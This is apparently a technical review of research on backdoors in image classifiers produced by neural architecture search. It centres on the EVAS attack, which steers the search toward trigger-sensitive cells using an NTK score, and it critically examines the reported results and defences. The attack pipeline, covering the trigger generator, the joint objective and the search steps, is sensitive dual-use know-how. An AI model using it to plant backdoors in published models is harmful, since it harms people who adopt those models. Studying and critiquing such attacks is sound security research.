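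Pang and colleagues describe most of the searched networks as similarly vulnerable, although their cells differ a good deal. SNAS has a depth of 2 and four skip connections, while DrNAS has a depth of 4 and one skip connection. If these features drove the vulnerability, SNAS should be clearly easier to attack. The results for the hand-designed networks are also hard to explain this way, because those networks were less vulnerable as a group even though ResNet and DenseNet depend heavily on skip connections.

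Trainability may not explain the skip connections. Shu and colleagues also kept the wiring of each searched cell and replaced its operations at random. The new cells learned almost as fast as the originals, so wiring seems to affect speed much more than the choice of operations. A preference for fast learners would then favour wide, shallow wiring, but not skip connections in particular. DARTS may select skip connections for another reason, such as the poor gradient estimates that Dong and colleagues blamed for the cells full of them on NATS-Bench.

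### Changing the DARTS cell

Pang and colleagues tested the explanation by making the DARTS cell deeper and by replacing its skip connections with 3-by-3 convolutions. They attacked the original cell, the cells with only one change, and the cell with both, using the same CIFAR-10 setup as before. The PGD columns give the evasion attack's success rate for each target class.

| Cell | Backdoor ASR | Clean accuracy drop (points) | PGD, second most likely class | PGD, least likely class |
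|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original DARTS | 99.9% | 2.7 | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 90.4% | 4.6 | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Skip connections replaced | 98.8% | 3.0 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 84.2% | 4.6 | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Making the cell deeper lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 9.5 percentage points, while replacing the skip connections in the original cell lowered it by only 1.1. Replacing them in the deeper cell lowered it by a further 6.2 points. Skip connections may therefore matter more in deep cells, where they give the training signal a shortcut past more operations. This is tentative, because there was only one cell of each kind and no repeat runs were reported.

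The attack also became easier to notice, because it lowered the deeper cells' clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 2.7. The changes make the attack harder, but a trigger that works 84% of the time is still a serious backdoor.

The modified cells, especially the deeper ones, also lost more accuracy than the original under label poisoning. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell has more trouble fitting the clean and poisoned data together. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that searched networks suffer more from wrong labels because they fit data easily. Both effects could occur, but then trainability alone does not predict how much damage poisoning will do.

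The modified cells resisted evasion and backdoor attacks better than the originals, but they resisted label poisoning worse. This also undermines the view of a backdoor as evasion plus poisoning. It makes sense that resistance to TrojanNN improved along with resistance to evasion, because TrojanNN optimises its trigger with gradients, as many evasion attacks do. Resistance to a backdoor attack with a fixed trigger might have worsened instead, as it did for label poisoning.

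The experiment shows that changing a cell can affect how easily an attacker backdoors it, but not why. Pang and colleagues do not report loss smoothness or gradient variance for the modified cells, so readers cannot tell whether these changed with the ASR. Replacing skip connections with convolutions also adds weights, since a skip connection has none. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that larger networks in a family usually resisted PGD better, so size could explain part of the improvement against evasion attacks.

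The experiment also does not test whether early judging causes the problem. Pang and colleagues suggest getting deeper cells either by rewiring them or by having DARTS take more training steps, for example five instead of one, before it adjusts the architecture. They do not say which method produced the deeper cell in the table. The result would be evidence that premature judging leads to shallow, vulnerable cells only if the extra steps produced that cell. All the cells were also variants of DARTS, and the same changes might not help NASNet or AmoebaNet.

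A more informative test would train many cells from one search space and compare each cell's smoothness and gradient variance with its attack success rate under several backdoor attacks. It would need to hold network size constant. The small NATS-Bench space would suit this well.

### Skip connections in other research

Pang and colleagues cite *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), a paper on adversarial examples, for the claim that skip connections help attackers. In a ResNet, gradients can flow back through a block of convolutions or around it along a skip connection. The paper reports that attacks on ResNet-18 succeeded more often when they used gradients from the skip connections. The resulting images were also better at fooling a separate VGG19 network. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) makes the same argument with a method that gives these gradients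 more weight.

This supports the idea that skip connections provide useful gradients, but the main finding is about the network the attacker uses to prepare the images. The victim, VGG19, has no skip connections. Neither paper shows that a victim with more skip connections is easier to backdoor. Skip connections may pose other security risks. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that removing them from a network's last stage made it harder to reconstruct private training data.

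Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, studied backdoors directly. They poisoned 5% of the training data for ResNet-18 and then weakened individual skip connections in the finished model. In some layers, the ASR fell faster than clean accuracy. They turned this into a defence for someone who receives a suspicious model and has some clean data:

1. The defender retrains the model on data with a trigger of their own and finds the layer where weakening the skip connection reduces the ASR most sharply.
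2. In the suspicious model, the defender removes the skip connection in that layer.
3. The defender trains that layer further on clean images to restore accuracy.

Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 96.96% to 0.31%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.02% to 89.08%. Removing the layer's skip connection was essential, since training the layer further with the connection in place left the ASR at 96.73%.

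Removal alone gave an ASR of zero, but it also left clean accuracy at 14.30%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A network that damaged can hardly perform any task, including a backdoor. Results on a second dataset, of traffic signs, are better evidence. Removing the connection lowered the BadNets ASR from 95.38% to 0.65%, while accuracy fell only from 98.25% to 97.61%. Results for other attacks were less clear. Against WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, removal alone reduced accuracy on the traffic signs to 22.41%.

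These results show that a backdoor in a trained ResNet can depend on particular skip connections, but not that the backdoor needed them to form. When Yang and colleagues weakened the gradients through all the skip connections during training, the ASR barely changed. They conclude that backdoors can also form in other parts of a network, and they note that existing attacks work on VGG. This training experiment tests more directly whether skip connections make an architecture easier to backdoor, and its result counts against the idea. Neural attention distillation, a defence that does not target skip connections, also reduced the BadNets ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%.

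*BadRes* (2022) describes residual connections, the kind of skip connection that ResNet uses, as a shortcut for triggers and presents an attack that uses them to amplify the trigger's effect. It reports an average ASR of 97%, with less than 1% of clean accuracy lost. The attack shows that residual connections can be exploited, but TrojanNN's success on VGG, which has none, suggests that an attacker may do just as well without them.

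Comparisons between architectures give mixed results. *BackdoorBench* found that attacks whose trigger varies from image to image generally worked less well on VGG-19-BN than on networks with residual connections, and it suggests that these connections may amplify the trigger's effect. With the fixed BadNets patch, however, VGG-19-BN was especially vulnerable. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of backdoor triggers, also reports an experiment in which VGG had a higher attack success rate than the other models. The gap was clearest at a poisoning rate of 0.005, and ResNet and GoogLeNet caught up at higher rates. If skip connections were the main cause of vulnerability, VGG, which has none, should have had the lowest attack success rate in that experiment.

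Architecture also seems to influence which triggers work on models that nobody has poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that exploit features a model has learned from ordinary data. Most worked better on other models from the same architecture family than on models from different families, although one built on ResNets worked across many architectures. Changing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had little effect. The result suggests that related architectures tend to learn similar exploitable features, but it doesn't show that skip connections or fast training are the reason.

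## How an attacker can steer the search toward trigger-sensitive architectures

EVAS replaces the accuracy proxy of an ordinary search with a score for how easily a trigger generator should learn to fool each candidate. The attacker then publishes the selected architecture as if it were normal. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023), the final version of the paper Pang and colleagues posted in 2022, adds the search settings and a further test of the score.

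### What the attacker needs at each stage

The attack relies on people using architectures that someone else found. Pang and colleagues think this is realistic because running a search takes a lot of computation. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* adds that automatically designed architectures are often hard to interpret, which makes it easier to hide a backdoor in them. The attacker doesn't need to poison the victim's training data or alter the weights.

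| Stage | What happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The attacker scores candidates and publishes the best one | Images like the victim's, a search space and a design for the trigger generator |
| Training | The victim trains the architecture from scratch on clean data | Nothing, provided the victim leaves the architecture unchanged |
| Preparation | The attacker trains the trigger generator | The victim's list of classes, and either the victim's trained weights or a substitute network trained on similar data |
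| Attack | The attacker submits images with triggers | A way to feed altered pixels to the model |

The search score uses neither the image labels nor the target class, so the attacker can choose the target class later.

Preparation is harder because a trigger generator learns from the gradients of one particular trained network. If the victim trained the architecture independently and kept the weights private, the attacker has to fit the generator to a substitute network and hope that its triggers also work on the victim's. In their default experiments, Pang and colleagues fitted the generator to the same network they then attacked, which matches a victim who takes the attacker's weights along with the architecture. Only their separate experiment, in which they retrained the network after fitting the generator, matches a victim who takes just the architecture.

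### The trigger generator

A fixed trigger must use the same pixels on every image, and a network that has only seen clean data has no reason to connect a white square in the corner with birds. According to Pang and colleagues, building a response to a fixed trigger into an architecture takes a hand-made trigger detector, which the attacker must then activate with poisoned training data. The need for poisoned data is doubtful, since *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* reports a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch on a new dataset. EVAS avoids the need for a detector by using input-aware triggers, which vary from image to image, an idea from a 2020 paper by Nguyen and Tran. The trigger generator might brighten the pixels around a frog's head in one photograph and the edge of a truck's roof in another.

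The generator consists of two convolutional networks with almost the same design. One produces the mask, with one value per pixel, and the other produces the pattern, with three colour values per pixel. Each network shrinks a 32-by-32 image to a 4-by-4 grid in three stages and then expands it back to full size. Pang and colleagues trained the mask network for 25 epochs and the pattern network for 10. Each network has about 720,000 convolution weights, counted from their list of layers.

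Pang and colleagues argue that this capacity makes architecture-level triggers feasible. It also makes a high attack success rate weaker evidence about the architecture, so comparison with other architectures matters more.

### The joint objective

Let $\alpha$ be the architecture, $\theta$ its weights and $\vartheta$ the weights of the generator $g$. The victim trains the network on clean images $x$ with labels $y$, which gives the weights

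$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_\alpha(x;\theta), y)\right].$$

Write $F_\alpha$ for the network with these trained weights. The attacker wants an architecture and a generator that make this sum small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{atk}(\alpha, \vartheta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(F_\alpha(x), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(F_\alpha(g(x;\vartheta)), t)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, and the second is the loss for the target class $t$ on triggered images. An ordinary backdoor attacker lowers both by changing the weights. Here the victim's clean training determines the weights, so the attacker can choose only $\alpha$ and $\vartheta$.

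The generator doesn't affect the clean loss, so for any one architecture the attacker trains it only to lower the triggered loss, and $\lambda$ matters only for comparing architectures. Suppose that, with the best generator for each, architecture A has a clean loss of 0.2 and a triggered loss of 1.0, while B has losses of 0.3 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 1.2 and 0.7, so the attacker prefers B. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they are 0.30 and 0.34, so the attacker prefers A.

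Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator brings the sum below a threshold. They give no value for the threshold, and the formula does not limit how much of the image the trigger may change. If the mask covered the whole image and the pattern were a photograph of a bird, any accurate classifier would label the result "bird", so every good architecture would count as exploitable. They presumably restricted the trigger somehow in their experiments, because it often failed, but the published settings list no such limit.

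Searching with this objective directly would take far too long. The weights $\theta_\alpha$ and the generator both depend on $\alpha$, so the attacker has to retrain the target network and the generator whenever the search changes $\alpha$. The EVAS search scores 4,050 candidates. If training each pair took two hours on one GPU, the search would need 8,100 GPU hours, or nearly a year on that GPU.

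### How the NTK predicts training speed

To avoid this training, EVAS uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to estimate how easily the generator would learn. The NTK describes how a step of gradient descent changes a network's outputs.

Take a network with two outputs and two weights. Its Jacobian $J$ is a table with one row for each output, listing how much that output changes per unit change in each weight. Let $e$ be the error, meaning the outputs minus their targets, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top e$. To a good approximation, that changes the outputs by $J$ times the same amount, so

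$$e_{new} \approx e - \eta JJ^\top e = (I - \eta\Theta)\,e, \qquad \Theta = JJ^\top.$$

The matrix $\Theta$ is the NTK. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of errors that shrinks at its own rate. If the eigenvalue is $\lambda_i$, each step multiplies that part of the error by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. The step size $\eta$ has to stay below $2/\lambda_{max}$, because above that the part with the largest eigenvalue grows. With the safe choice $\eta = 1/\lambda_{max}$, each step multiplies the slowest part of the error by $1 - 1/\kappa$, where $\kappa = \lambda_{max}/\lambda_{min}$ is the condition number.

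Compare two Jacobians:

$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

With $J_1$, each weight controls one output. The NTK is the identity matrix, so both eigenvalues are 1 and $\kappa = 1$. One step of size 1 removes the whole error.

With $J_2$, the NTK is

$$\Theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2.1\\ 2.1 & 2.21\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 4.2076 and 0.0024. The condition number is about 1,770. Both weights now push both outputs in nearly the same direction, which makes it hard to move the outputs apart. To raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1, the weights have to change by 21 and −20, compared with 1 and −1 for $J_1$. At the safe step size, halving the slow part of the error takes about 1,230 steps.

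*Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) introduced this condition number as a score for architecture search. Computing it requires no training or labels. The theory behind the score applies to infinitely wide networks, where the NTK stays constant during training, as *NASI* (2021) explains, so the initial kernel determines the course of training. In a real network, $J$ changes during training.

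Even in the toy case, $\kappa$ leaves out the size of the gradients, which matters to an attacker. Multiplying every entry of $J$ by 0.1 leaves $\kappa$ unchanged but makes the outputs move 100 times more slowly at a given step size. Pang and colleagues train the generator with Adam, which partly compensates for this by adjusting its steps to the size of the gradients.

The condition number $\kappa$ also doesn't account for the attacker's goal. Suppose the two outputs of the $J_2$ network are its "bird" scores for two images, and the attacker wants to raise both by 1. The weights push both outputs in the same direction, so a single step at the safe step size removes about 97.5% of the error. If the attacker instead wants to raise one score and lower the other, about 57% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. The condition number is 1,770 in both cases. An attacker who wants the same answer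 for every image may therefore do well against a network that ranks as hard to train by $\kappa$.

### The score that EVAS uses

EVAS treats the generator and the target as one long network. An image enters the generator, the triggered image goes into the target, and the target returns its prediction. Pang and colleagues take the gradients of that prediction with respect to the generator's weights alone:

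$$\hat\Theta(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\theta}\left[J_g J_g^\top\right], \qquad J_g = \frac{\partial f(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta}$$

The score is the condition number of $\hat\Theta(\vartheta)$. A low score should mean that a generator can quickly learn to control the target's predictions.

By the chain rule, $J_g$ is the product of two factors, the effect of the generator's weights on the pixels and the effect of the pixels on the target's prediction. The generator has the same design for every candidate, so the scores differ mainly because of the second factor. This makes the score better suited to finding trigger-sensitive architectures than the weight gradients used in the 2021 explanation of why fast-training networks are vulnerable.

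The attacker doesn't know what weights the victim will end up with. The expectation therefore averages over random starting weights $\theta$ as well as over images, so that the score doesn't depend on one lucky initialisation. The order of the operations matters, though. The formula averages the matrices first and takes the condition number afterwards. Suppose two initialisations give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.001\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0.001 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

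Each has a condition number of 1,000, but their average is 0.5005 times the identity matrix, which has a condition number of 1. An architecture could therefore get a perfect score even though the generator would train slowly against every network. Pang and colleagues do not report how many initialisations or images they averaged over.

The formula also cannot be exactly what they computed. They define $f$ as a vector of class probabilities, which always add up to 1. With two classes, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, so if a weight raises one by $a$, it lowers the other by $a$. The matrix is then

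$$\begin{pmatrix}a^2 & -a^2\\ -a^2 & a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are $2a^2$ and 0. Dividing by zero gives an infinite condition number. The same happens with more classes and more weights, because no change can raise all the probabilities at once, and averaging doesn't help. The published scores are finite, so the code must do something slightly different. It may use the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities, or compare gradients between images, as other NTK scores do. Anyone who wants to reproduce the score should start from the published code and not from the equation.

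### The evolutionary search

EVAS searches the NATS-Bench cell space with regularised evolution, a standard method that replaces old candidates instead of bad ones:

1. The program fills a pool with 50 random cells and scores each one.
2. It draws 10 cells from the pool at random and picks the one with the lowest score.
3. It copies that cell and changes one operation at random, for example a skip connection to a 3-by-3 convolution.
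4. It scores the copy and puts it in the pool in place of the oldest cell.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 4,000 iterations, then returns the cell with the lowest score.

Suppose the best of the 10 cells scores 12 and its mutated copy scores 9. The copy will probably have the lowest score in some of the next draws and pass on its structure. If the copy scores 20 instead, it still enters the pool but rarely becomes a parent. The program discards cells by age, so a cell that got a low score by chance will eventually drop out, and its structure will persist only if its descendants also get low scores.

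The printed algorithm contains a small error. It records the position of the best cell in the pool, not the cell itself. When that cell becomes the oldest, a new cell replaces it at the same position, and the algorithm may return the new cell even if its score is worse. Storing a copy of the best cell would fix this.

Each cell has 24 neighbours, because each of its six connections can take four other operations, and six changes are enough to turn any cell into any other. The search scores 4,050 cells, counting repeats. Scoring all 15,625 would take less than four times as many evaluations, and scoring only the roughly 6,500 distinct cells that Dong and colleagues counted would take about 1.6 times as many. At 700 milliseconds per cell, the upper end of the range that *CoRA-NAS* reports for ordinary proxies, scoring the full space would take about three hours. Even if averaging over initialisations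 made the EVAS score ten times slower, it would take about 30 hours on one machine. The attacker would then know for certain which cell has the lowest score. Evolution is necessary only in larger spaces, such as those with more than $10^{20}$ architectures.

The search ignores clean accuracy. This works on NATS-Bench because most of its cells are reasonably accurate, and because Dong and colleagues have published the accuracy of every cell, so an attacker can discard the poor ones. In a search space without published accuracies, the attacker would need to add an accuracy proxy to the score, and optimizing for accuracy might conflict with optimizing for trigger sensitivity.

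### The test on 900 architectures

To test whether the score predicts vulnerability, Pang and colleagues drew 900 random architectures. They trained each one on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy, then trained a generator against it and measured the ASR. Architectures with low scores tended to have high ASRs. The score was only weakly related to clean accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most architectures.

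This is the best evidence for the score because it compares the score with what it is meant to predict. Pang and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but don't give a coefficient. They do report Kendall's $\tau$ for two related comparisons. $\tau$ is the share of all architecture pairs that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in the opposite order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation and −1 means perfect disagreement.

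The condition number of the target's own NTK, without any generator, had a $\tau$ of −0.385 with clean accuracy, as one would expect if networks that train easily are more accurate. Its $\tau$ with the ASR was only 0.100. If fast training made a network easy to attack, networks with low condition numbers should have had higher ASRs, giving a clearly negative $\tau$. How fast the target itself trains therefore seems to matter little for networks trained only on clean data. Fast training could still help the attack in the 2021 experiments, where the attacker retrained the model with TrojanNN.

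The other comparison, between clean accuracy and ASR, gave a $\tau$ of −0.390, so the more accurate network had the lower ASR in about 70% of pairs. Pang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between two functions in the same model, one for clean images and one for triggered ones. That explanation suits an ordinary backdoor, but here training taught the network only to classify clean images. They also infer from the trade-off that a search for high ASR alone can find accurate, vulnerable architectures, although a trade-off would normally suggest the opposite. If the relation also holds among the most accurate cells, an ordinary search for accuracy on NATS-Bench would be less likely to return the kind of cell that EVAS looks for.

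The score saves an attacker work only if they trust it without repeating this test, which requires training 900 target networks and 900 generators. An attacker who has trained that many can skip the score and publish the architecture with the highest measured ASR. The chance that 900 random draws include at least one architecture from the most vulnerable 1% of the space is above 99.9%, and for the most vulnerable 0.1% it is about 59%.

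A smaller experiment better shows how well the score separates similar cells. Pang and colleagues took the cell that EVAS had found and tried all 25 combinations of operations on two of its connections, 0→1 and 0→3. The EVAS cell had the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest ASR, 81.5%. The cell with the next lowest score, 3.68, had an ASR of only 46.8%, while one with a score of 19.43 reached 52.5%. The published numbers give a $\tau$ of −0.37 across all 25 cells and −0.31 without the EVAS cell. Lower scores tend to go with higher ASR, but a search that had stopped at the cell with the second-lowest score would have returned an unremarkable architecture.

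### How reliable NTK scores are

Pang and colleagues cite earlier work to support the NTK as a predictor of trainability, but one of the papers they cite reaches a much less favourable conclusion about using it in architecture search. In *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) point out that NTK scores had been shown to work only in NAS-Bench-201, the earlier version of the search space that EVAS uses. They then tested the scores on 1,000 random architectures from each of several other spaces.

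The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each score and final accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mok and colleagues reverse the sign of the condition number, so a higher $\tau$ is better in both columns.

| Search space | Condition number before training | Label-gradient alignment after one epoch |
|---|---:|---:|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| DARTS | 0.145 | 0.408 |
| ENAS | 0.162 | 0.416 |
| NASNet | 0.146 | 0.357 |
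| AmoebaNet | 0.013 | 0.396 |

A $\tau$ of 0.162 means that the score ranks about 58% of pairs correctly, and 0.013 means about 51%, barely better than chance. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) had reported a correlation of −0.59 between the condition number and accuracy, without reversing the condition number's sign.

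These results concern the target's own NTK and its accuracy, whereas EVAS uses the generator's NTK to predict ASR, so they don't directly refute the EVAS score. But Pang and colleagues tested their score only in the kind of space where NTK scores do best. It is an open question whether it would work on the DARTS or AmoebaNet spaces, which are closer to what people use in practice. An attacker would need the score most in those spaces, because they are too large to score exhaustively.

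Mok and colleagues also divided the NAS-Bench-201 architectures into ten groups by accuracy and checked how well NTK scores ranked architectures within each group. They drew 100 architectures from each group 20 times, and in most groups the correlation changed a great deal between draws. NTK scores can evidently tell good architectures from terrible ones more reliably than they can tell good ones apart. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, similarly argues from theory that a condition number computed from a small batch of images is noisy and possibly biased, but that this is acceptable because a search mostly uses it to discard bad architectures. EVAS uses its score for the harder task of finding the single most vulnerable cell.

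The choice of starting weights is probably not the main weakness of EVAS. When Mok and colleagues changed the random distribution of these weights, the condition number kept most of its correlation with accuracy, while two other NTK scores lost nearly all of theirs under one distribution. The results did depend on how the program handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number generally did better with fixed statistics than with statistics from the current batch. Pang and colleagues don't say which they used.

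The NTK also changes during training, which is a more serious difficulty. Mok and colleagues tracked it for five architectures and found that its correlation with the initial NTK fell rapidly over the first few epochs, then levelled off. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) compared a real network with a simulation that kept the initial NTK throughout. The real network trained much faster, even when the simulation scaled up the kernel to match its final size. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) found that predictions from infinitely wide networks did not hold for practical architectures of realistic width.

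This matters more for EVAS than for an ordinary search, which scores an untrained network to predict how that network will train. EVAS scores a generator connected to an untrained target, but the attacker will train the generator against a trained target, which may respond quite differently to its input pixels. The correlation across the 900 architectures suggests that the score remains useful despite this difference. The theory doesn't explain why, so it gives no assurance that the same would happen with a deeper network, another generator or a different kind of data.

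Mok and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the label-gradient alignment in the table, which measures whether images with the same label have similar gradients after a few epochs of training. After a single epoch, it did better than the condition number in all five spaces. An attacker could adapt the idea by training each target briefly and checking whether the generator's gradients point toward the target class. That would address both the changing kernel and the missing goal in the toy case, but every candidate would need some training. Pang and colleagues do not test this version.

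More recent architecture search methods treat the NTK condition number as one signal among several. *Chimera* (2024), a search method for object detectors that use event cameras, combines it with another gradient-based score and with counts of parameters and arithmetic operations. *InTrain* (2026) proposes a measure of trainability that combines which functions a network can represent with how stably gradients pass through it. *ZAPS* notes that each proxy measures a different property and chooses a set of proxies that don't duplicate one another. All three search for good networks and don't consider triggers, but an attacker could combine scores in the same way.

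*Training-free Neural Architecture Search through Variance of Knowledge of Deep Network Weights* (2025) presents a proxy designed to provide information that network size does not, since a score that mostly tracks size adds little to a parameter count. The same concern applies to the 900-architecture test, because Pang and colleagues don't report how their score relates to size. On NATS-Bench, a cell with more 3-by-3 convolutions has more weights, and Devaguptapu and colleagues found that size affects resistance to evasion attacks. Comparing the score with ASR among cells of equal size would show whether it measures anything beyond size. No independent replication of the test appears to have been published.

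## What the steered-search experiments show

On all three datasets that Pang and colleagues tried, a trigger generator fooled the cell found by EVAS more often than it fooled ResNet18 or two random cells. They tested only this cell in detail. The generator also fooled the comparison networks on 32% to 60% of images, and swapping one operation in the EVAS cell lowered its attack success rate to about ResNet18's level or lower. It is therefore unclear how much of the high success rate comes from the cell's structure, and whether "backdoor" is the right name for it.

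### Attack success on three datasets

Pang and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10, then used the same cell on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet16, a 120-class subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. For each dataset, they trained every network on clean images and fitted a new generator to it. The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16 |
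|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EVAS cell | 81.5% (94.3%) | 61.0% (71.5%) | 55.8% (45.9%) |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% (96.1%) | 53.5% (78.1%) | 42.3% (47.6%) |
| Random I | 53.2% (91.9%) | 42.4% (67.1%) | 37.5% (39.3%) |
| Random II | 47.0% (92.1%) | 47.2% (67.2%) | 32.2% (39.5%) |

The EVAS cell came first on every dataset, even though the weights and the generator were new each time. This is good evidence that the cell itself contributes to the result. Its lead over ResNet18 was 21.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.6 on ImageNet16.

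Pang and colleagues observe that all the networks had a higher ASR on simpler datasets and suggest that complex data interferes with the backdoor. However, Random II had almost the same ASR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The datasets also differ in their number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the attacker has to push an image into one of 100 narrow classes, which may be harder on any network.

ResNet18 had the highest clean accuracy on every dataset, beating the EVAS cell by 6.6 points on CIFAR-100, so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would have chosen ResNet18. The attack is more plausible if the buyer has already decided to use a searched cell, since the EVAS cell was clearly more accurate than the two random ones.

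### Fine-tuning and retraining

A victim might not use the attacker's weights as they are. Pang and colleagues tested two alternatives. In the first, the victim fine-tunes the network on clean data for 50 epochs. In the second, the victim keeps only the architecture, starts from new random weights and trains from scratch. The generator stayed fixed in both tests, so it had to fool a network it had not been fitted to. These are the attack success rates:

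| Network | CIFAR-10, original | Fine-tuned | Retrained | CIFAR-100, original | Fine-tuned | Retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EVAS cell | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% | 61.0% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% | 53.5% | 50.4% | 44.4% |
| Random I | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| Random II | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 25.4% | 39.2% |

After retraining on CIFAR-10, the EVAS cell's ASR was still 64.6%, about twice ResNet18's. This is the most important number for a victim who takes only the architecture. Pang and colleagues argue that the ASR stayed high because a backdoor in the architecture depends less on the weights than one in the model, and because the search favoured this independence by averaging its score over random starting weights.

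The comparison with the other networks does not support either explanation well. The EVAS cell lost 16.9 points on CIFAR-10 when retrained, while Random I lost 13.5 and Random II, which nobody had selected for resistance to retraining, lost only 2.0. On CIFAR-100, the EVAS cell lost 11.5 points, more than any other network, but stayed ahead because of its initial lead.

A trigger can survive retraining for reasons that have little to do with a backdoor. If the generator learns to draw something that looks like part of a bird, any network trained to recognise birds may respond to it. Pang and colleagues do not report fitting the generator to one architecture and testing it on another, which would show how much of its success carries over in this way. If the generator fitted to the EVAS cell also fooled ResNet18 on most images, the attack's success would come from the generator or the data,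 not the cell.

Some details are reason for caution about the individual numbers. Fine-tuning starts from the weights the generator already fits, so it should hurt the attack less than retraining. On CIFAR-100, however, it cut Random II's ASR to 25.4%, compared with 39.2% after retraining. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered every network's clean accuracy by 3.9 to 6.3 points. A victim would be unlikely to keep a network that had lost so much accuracy, so the test is weak evidence about fine-tuning done well.

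Three of the eight clean accuracies after retraining match the original ones to the second decimal place: 71.54% for the EVAS cell on CIFAR-100, and 91.91% and 67.09% for Random I on the two datasets. On a test set of 10,000 images, each match means the retrained model made exactly as many errors as the original. One match could happen by chance, but three look more like a copying error. The ASRs all changed, so the mistake, if there was one, may not affect them.

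### A few poisoned images

Pang and colleagues also let the attacker add images with generated triggers to the clean fine-tuning data, and raised the share of these images from zero to 0.01%. At 0.01%, the ASR on the EVAS network reached almost 100%, with no visible loss of clean accuracy. If the victim fine-tunes on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 0.01% is five images.

In most poisoning attacks, five images would be far too few to teach a network an unfamiliar trigger. Here the generator had already fitted its triggers to the network and succeeded on about three-quarters of images before any poisoning, so the poisoned images only had to strengthen an existing response. The network was also trained on each poisoned image once in each of the 50 epochs.

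The experiment shows how dangerous it is to combine a fitted generator with a little poisoned data. The result cannot be attributed to the EVAS cell, or to the architecture search that produced it, because the published plot includes no other network. After clean fine-tuning, ResNet18 already had an ASR of 53.9%, and five poisoned images might have raised that to nearly 100% too.

### Thirty-two versions of the cell

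Pang and colleagues varied the operations in the EVAS cell to find out what makes it vulnerable. The cell has a skip connection on 0→3 and a convolution on each of its other five connections. Each convolution can be 1-by-1 or 3-by-3, which gives $2^5 = 32$ versions, including the original. Pang and colleagues trained each version and measured its clean accuracy and ASR. The 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference version report the same 32 pairs of numbers.

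Pang and colleagues describe all 32 cells as having high ASRs, from about 50% to 90%, but only two are above 70%, at 79.7% and 87.1%. The other 30 range from 48.5% to 69.9%. The median for all 32 is 58.0%, slightly below ResNet18's 59.7%, and 19 were harder to attack than ResNet18.

The highest ASR belongs to a cell with 3-by-3 convolutions on 0→1 and 2→3 and 1-by-1 convolutions on 0→2, 1→2 and 1→3. Changing any one of them had a dramatic effect:

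| Change to the most vulnerable cell | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87.05% | 94.26% |
| 0→1 becomes 1-by-1 | 52.56% | 92.77% |
| 0→2 becomes 3-by-3 | 59.88% | 94.16% |
| 1→2 becomes 3-by-3 | 57.20% | 94.36% |
| 1→3 becomes 3-by-3 | 48.46% | 94.13% |
| 2→3 becomes 1-by-1 | 53.97% | 93.45% |
| 0→2 and 1→2 both become 3-by-3 | 79.74% | 94.20% |

Each single swap lowered the ASR by at least 27 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points at most and once even rose.

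No single operation accounts for the vulnerability. Averaged over the other choices, ASR is 5.4 points higher with a 1-by-1 convolution on 1→3 than with a 3-by-3 convolution. On 2→3, ASR is 3.2 points higher with the 3-by-3 convolution. The differences for the other three connections are 1.5 points or less. Adding these effects together predicts an ASR of about 65% for the most vulnerable cell. The highest prediction, 66%, is for the cell with a 3-by-3 convolution on 1→2, but that cell's measured ASR was 57.2%.

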